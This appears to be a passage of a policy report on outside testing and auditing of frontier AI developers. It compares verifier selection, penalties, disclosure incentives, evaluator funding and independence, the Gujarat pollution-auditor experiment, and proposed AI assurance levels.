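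### Competing verifiers and the lenient choice

Many of the ideas behind licensed verifiers come from Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of that bill, and Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Freedman argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can write rules. In a statement published by Fathom, he proposes "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Government would set the goal and license the verifiers, who would compete to find better ways of checking whether developers meet it.

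The argument about speed is strong. A law passed in 2023 might have required the testing methods used on GPT-4, which would reveal little about hundreds of agents cooperating on a message board. For the same reason, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the FRONTIER Act sets no detailed technical standards.

The obvious objection is that the developer chooses which verifier to hire, and will tend to choose a lenient one. More competition can make this worse. Suppose each verifier's strictness is a random number between 0 and 100, and a developer always hires the least strict. With *n* verifiers to choose from, the average strictness of the one it hires is:

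100 / (*n* + 1)

The average is 50 with one verifier, 20 with four and 10 with nine. This happens even if nobody is corrupt, just as a developer on LMArena can gain from luck by entering many variants. Verifiers who want more clients may also become less strict over time.

Real developers would not always choose this way. Some want to find their own mistakes, and a certificate from a verifier known to be lenient may be worth little to customers. The FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to hold a licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They would lose the licence if models they approved turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

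Licence removal is the most important of these protections, but disasters are too rare to show which verifiers are lenient. If a lenient verifier approves a developer whose models have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe for ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The verifier would look as good as a strict one for most of that time. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence without waiting for a disaster, but would need enough skilled staff to repeat some of the verifier's work. The Commerce Department's existing testing centre, formerly called CAISI, had a small budget and no permanent leader in late 2026.

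A simpler remedy would be for the government to assign verifiers to developers, perhaps by lot, and pay them from a levy on the industry. The verifiers could still compete to develop better methods, but they would gain nothing by being lenient with a developer. None of the American laws does this. The Commission's power under Article 92 comes closest, since the developer doesn't choose the examiner.

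### What refusal costs

The laws differ most in how hard they make it for a developer to say no:

| Law | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the result | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state, and the public in redacted form | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
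| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | None for developers that decline an audit |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed verifiers for the largest companies | The government; the public sees the yearly audit in redacted form | $1 million per violation per day |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million. A year of daily fines for one violation of the FRONTIER Act would come to $365 million. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois would be $1 million, or less than half an hour of the company's revenue. A fine of that size probably matters less to large developers than the embarrassment of being sued by the state's attorney general.

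The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The six companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, a year before Illinois requires one. A signatory that missed the deadline might worry about annoying an administration that had already cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models, but that pressure depends on whether officials care about the audits. Companies can also decide what counts as keeping the promise, as OpenAI did when it presented its November agreements with embedded evaluators as supporting its commitments.

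## How developers' interests affect outside testing: the cases compared

The table compares one example from each of the eight cases. A dash marks a term that public accounts leave unclear.

| Case | Model version | Safeguards | Information | Time | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group on the public API | Released product | On | Public documents; often only a summary of the reasoning | No limit, from launch day | The group | The group, within the terms of service |
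| ARC Evals on GPT-4, 2023 | Early versions, no fine-tuning | — | — | — | — | OpenAI, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Pre-release checkpoints | — | Some raw reasoning; answers to a checklist | Three weeks | METR, with free access | METR, after OpenAI's review |
| UK AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Helpful-only versions; prototype safeguards | Some switched off | Internal misuse policy; monitors' reasoning | About three months | British government | — |
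| Private tests on LMArena, 2025 | Unreleased variants | — | — | — | — | The developer |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | None (main model unavailable) | Not relevant | About 1,300 transcripts; talks with nine researchers | Six days | METR, with $400,000 in free API credits | METR, but OpenAI could redact |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from 2026 | Selected models and checkpoints | Part of what Apollo examines | Training code, data and rewards; approved staff | Four months | — | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
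| European Commission under Article 92, from 2026 | Whatever it requests | Can ask to change the system | Source code, weights, an employee's level of access | — | Presumably the Commission | The Commission |

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access over these three years. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the early versions of GPT-4 it received, while Apollo Research is due to read OpenAI's training code and records. Developers' control over who gets access loosened much less. In six of the eight rows, the evaluator needed the developer's consent. The exceptions are the university group, which sees only the finished product, and the European Commission, which can demand access but needs a reason to open an evaluation.

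A developer that never gave outside testers access would not appear in the table, so the industry as a whole is probably less open than these cases suggest.

### Where a developer's interest can act

A developer can benefit from its control over testing by not sharing a model, without falsifying any results. METR marks 12 of the 15 entries on its list of model evaluations as partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, and METR did them without the developers' involvement. The list therefore has no evaluation of a closed model done without its developer's involvement. It also has no models from Google, Meta or xAI, though xAI has given METR access and free tokens. Readers can't tell whether those companies refused an evaluation or METR never asked for one.

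A developer that shares a model can choose who tests it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access. The developer can also limit what testers do, as when OpenAI did not let ARC Evals fine-tune GPT-4. It can give testers access late, and SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra. It may also control which results the public sees. On LMArena, for example, a developer can test several variants privately and withdraw the scores.

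Restrictions that look minor individually can add up. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of these five decisions leaves an 80 percent chance that the flaw will come to light. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the public learns of the flaw is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Each restriction can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have given SecureBio only a short time to test because it wanted to limit bad news, or because its engineers finished the model late. Outsiders usually can't tell which, so it's harder to know what to conclude when a developer publishes no outside results.

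### What silence reveals

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence if disclosure is free, buyers can check what the seller discloses, and buyers know the seller has information to disclose.

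Suppose ten models have safety grades from 1 to 10, one at each grade. Each developer knows its own model's grade, and a test would reveal it to everyone. The public assumes any untested model has the average grade of all the untested models, which at first is 5.5. A developer that would neither gain nor lose by testing chooses to test.

If testing is free, developers whose models have grades 6 to 10 all test them, because otherwise the public would think the models worse than they are. The remaining grades, 1 to 5, average 3, so the developers of models with grades 3, 4 and 5 test too. The last two grades average 1.5, so the developer of the grade 2 model also tests. Only the worst model remains untested, and everyone can work out its grade.

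Now suppose that testing costs the developer the equivalent of 2 grade points in staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. A developer with grade *g* tests only if:

*g* − 2 ≥ average grade of the untested models

At first, only developers with models graded 8, 9 or 10 have them tested. The remaining models average 4, so those graded 6 and 7 are tested next. The average of the rest then falls to 3, and the model graded 5 is tested. The last four average 2.5, but testing the model graded 4 would leave its developer only 2 points after the cost of the test, so the process stops. The public treats all four untested models as 2.5, which overrates grades 1 and 2 and underrates grades 3 and 4. A model may therefore go untested because it is mediocre and testing is expensive, rather than because it is especially dangerous. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) analyses costs of this kind.

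Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, pointed out that a company can more easily excuse its silence when the public can't tell whether it has a result to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but there are two developers at each grade, one with a test result and one that never had a chance to get one. The developers with results of 5 or more publish them. The silent group then consists of ten developers without results, whose grades add up to 55, and four with bad results, whose grades add up to 10. Its average is (55 + 10) / 14, or about 4.6. Developers at the same four grades hide their results as in the example with costs, but the public now assigns them 4.6 instead of 2.5, and the worst model gains the most relative to its true grade.

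None of these papers is about AI, so applying them to frontier models is an inference, but it seems reasonable because AI developers have several excuses of the kind Dye described. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers could test their models with methods Scale was developing with the US institute and "choose whether to share the results" with the institute. Someone who saw no result would not know whether a test had taken place. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can say that it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards sometimes don't name the evaluators involved.

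A developer could give up this excuse by announcing each outside test when it begins. It could still keep the model's details secret, but people would notice if the result never appeared. Evaluators could make the announcement themselves if their contracts allowed it. Some of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts would make this difficult, since they treat the agreement's terms as confidential.

The theory also assumes that a test produces a grade everyone understands. Real evaluations produce long reports with many caveats, and most customers won't notice which reports are missing. Even a well-publicised refusal might therefore harm a developer less than it does in the example.

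### Why a developer might want to be tested

Developers have good reasons to invite outside testers. The most obvious is to find faults before they become expensive, such as the two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Brundage and colleagues add that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and that outsiders are less likely to do so. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can supplement a company's expertise and add independence to its methods.

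Outside testing can also help sales. A bank or government department that can't assess a model itself may prefer one that an outsider has examined. Without outside checks, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less on backing them up. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Manufacturers choose to pay for its certificate when people avoid products without one.

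Liability can give a developer a reason to commission outside testing or to avoid it. A good audit could help the developer in court, and an insurer might offer better terms to businesses that use the model. Some insurers have excluded AI harms because they can't estimate the risk. But an outside report that warned of a danger could become evidence against a developer that released the model anyway, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning one.

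Government pressure has become more important, although much of it is still informal. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire an outside auditor. CNBC (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to support its plan for verification organisations. A company that pays for testing can have a commercial reason to want such a law, because a federal requirement would make its rivals pay too. Aviation industry leaders likewise championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

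These incentives are strongest for faults that customers would notice. They are weaker for a catastrophe that mostly harms people who never bought the product, and for a model the developer uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so letting outsiders examine it would not have directly helped OpenAI's sales. Reputation still matters in such cases, but it can also discourage openness. Brundage and colleagues note that reports of safety incidents can lead to hostile press coverage, which gives companies a reason to obscure the incidents.

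### How evaluators are funded

METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and is funded by donations. Its first large grant was about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects. The grant was part of about $38 million for Canary, METR's collaboration with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Its supporters include the AI Security Institute and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

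METR's rules on donations seem to have become stricter. In an undated forum post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), its founder wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such money below half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding helps keep its research accurate.

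Other evaluators depend on donors or investors. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Vals AI is a business, and CNBC reports that it raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. A donor may lose interest in AI, and an investor will eventually want profits, but neither necessarily cares whether a particular model does well. Anthropic, which pays Accenture for Accenture's evaluation work, does care how well its own models do.

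*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several other ways an assessor can lose its independence. The assessor might rely on regular contracts from one company, or employ people who hold shares in that company or hope to work there later. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

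Personal ties are harder to avoid in a field this small. NPR reports that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR disclosed both facts itself and has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few people able to do the work.

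Access is harder to replace than money. If OpenAI stopped paying an evaluator, a foundation could make up the difference, but nobody else can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. METR removes only part of its dependence by refusing payment, and concern about future invitations still affected how it drafted its Hugging Face report. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators across the field may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put their access at risk. A LessWrong commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* considers evaluators' worry about losing API access a much better criticism than their personal connections. That seems right, because losing access would prevent an evaluator from writing its next report, while a friendship might not affect the report at all.

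Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. With $71 million, METR can more easily refuse bad terms, but a developer can then invite a less demanding evaluator. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum conditions. The AEF-1 standard could serve this purpose, though SecureBio follows it and still ran a very short test of Astra.

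### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

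The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up readings so that plants would pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants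 accounted for most of the reduction.

The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Back-checks alone could be a strong deterrent. If inspectors repeat a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who has falsified ten has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them repeated.

The main lesson probably carries over to AI. Gujarat auditors doing the same job reported much more honestly when the company under audit no longer chose and paid them. An AI evaluator that wants another invitation is in a similar position to an auditor under the old system. Outright falsification seems much less likely, since evaluators have public reputations and some publish their methods, but many honest choices about harnesses, budgets and wording could still favour the developer. Developers' own safety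 frameworks also set thresholds, similar to the legal limit, above which they promise expensive safeguards, so a result just below a threshold deserves some extra suspicion.

Back-checks would suit some AI tests. A government could have a second team repeat a random selection of the first team's experiments on the same checkpoint. Once the model was on sale, anyone could repeat some of those experiments through the public API.

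Other parts of the experiment fit AI less well. Particulate pollution is a physical quantity, so two competent teams with the same instrument should get similar readings. But AI evaluators who use different harnesses can get very different scores without either being incompetent or wrong. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors to assign at random. There are a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, and a lottery among all of them might send a group that studies deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. A government would have to choose at random from the groups qualified in each subject, and some subjects may have only two or three.

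The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's plants to admit an auditor, whose report went to a regulator, whereas most AI developers can still refuse outside testing. Assigning evaluators at random would do little good if a developer could reject the one assigned, or give it only four days with an early checkpoint. Evaluators who are independently assigned and paid therefore also need a right of access, like the European Commission's under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

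### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed set of remedies in January 2026. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Many of his co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from the audits the paper proposes. According to the paper, its co-authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

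Like METR, they want outsiders to examine whole companies instead of single models. One reason is what they call "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broad permissions, so an accurate audit of its best-behaved product can still give a misleading picture of the company.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

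| Level | Length | Access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, reasoning, some internal information | Early pilots completed |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
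| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at either of the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception by the company. Auditors at AAL-4 would try to rule out deception, partly by checking how the company used its computing power to see whether it had trained a model in secret.

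The scale helps because a term like "independent audit" could describe any of these levels. It also roughly measures progress. METR's October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic appears to provide much of the access that AAL-2 requires. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI matches AAL-2 on length and some of the records, but OpenAI's control over staff contact would make the interviews less useful. Both came several months after AAL-2 should have been feasible by the paper's estimate.

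Its rules on independence draw on financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, people should wait before moving between auditor and developer, and contracts should have standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it. Companies would then gain less from refusing, but only if the auditor didn't depend on their goodwill.

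The rule against depending on a single client would be hard to apply. Other professions have often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with clients that pay equal fees would need at least ten to meet the first limit and seven to meet the second. There may not be that many frontier developers seeking audits, and several auditors would be competing for them. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could also serve other AI companies.

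The paper identifies the problem with payment but doesn't choose a solution. It lists insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money, and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to investigate the risk of the largest disasters. A levy with independently assigned testers would be closer to the Gujarat system.

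Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees accountants of US public companies. To persuade developers to accept audits, they suggest clearer rules on insurance and audit requirements in government purchasing. The purchasing requirements would put pressure on companies that want government contracts, but would have much less effect on a developer that keeps its most dangerous model for its own research.

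Some of the technical obstacles are getting smaller. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure testing in which, Google DeepMind staff wrote, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such a setup would protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, at least for tests that consist of prompts.

### Access and evidence

Deep access does not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make results useful now that companies have promised access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

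Several of the cases support the distinction between how much access testers have and how conclusive their evidence is. METR had deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not measure its time horizon reliably, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack received more transcripts than they could read. By contrast, a tester with only the public API can sometimes get conclusive evidence that a product is dangerous.

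Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI systems is not keeping up with the systems themselves, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. His company may have an interest in the subject, but common tools would at least make it easier to compare different evaluators' results. They would not help an evaluator who had too little time to use them, or one whose contract kept the results private.

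Even good evidence may not lead to action. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 211 adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, 179 of which met the criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

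The 86 percent figure probably overstates the share of findings that companies ignored. A fix counted as a response only if it was public and credited the outside finding, so a developer that quietly retrained a filter would appear to have done nothing. Some companies may also have already known about a problem. But outsiders can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix, just as they can't tell whether a developer that publishes no test result has none or is hiding a bad one. A developer could clear up much of this by publishing a short reply to each serious finding, explaining what it had changed or why it had changed nothing.
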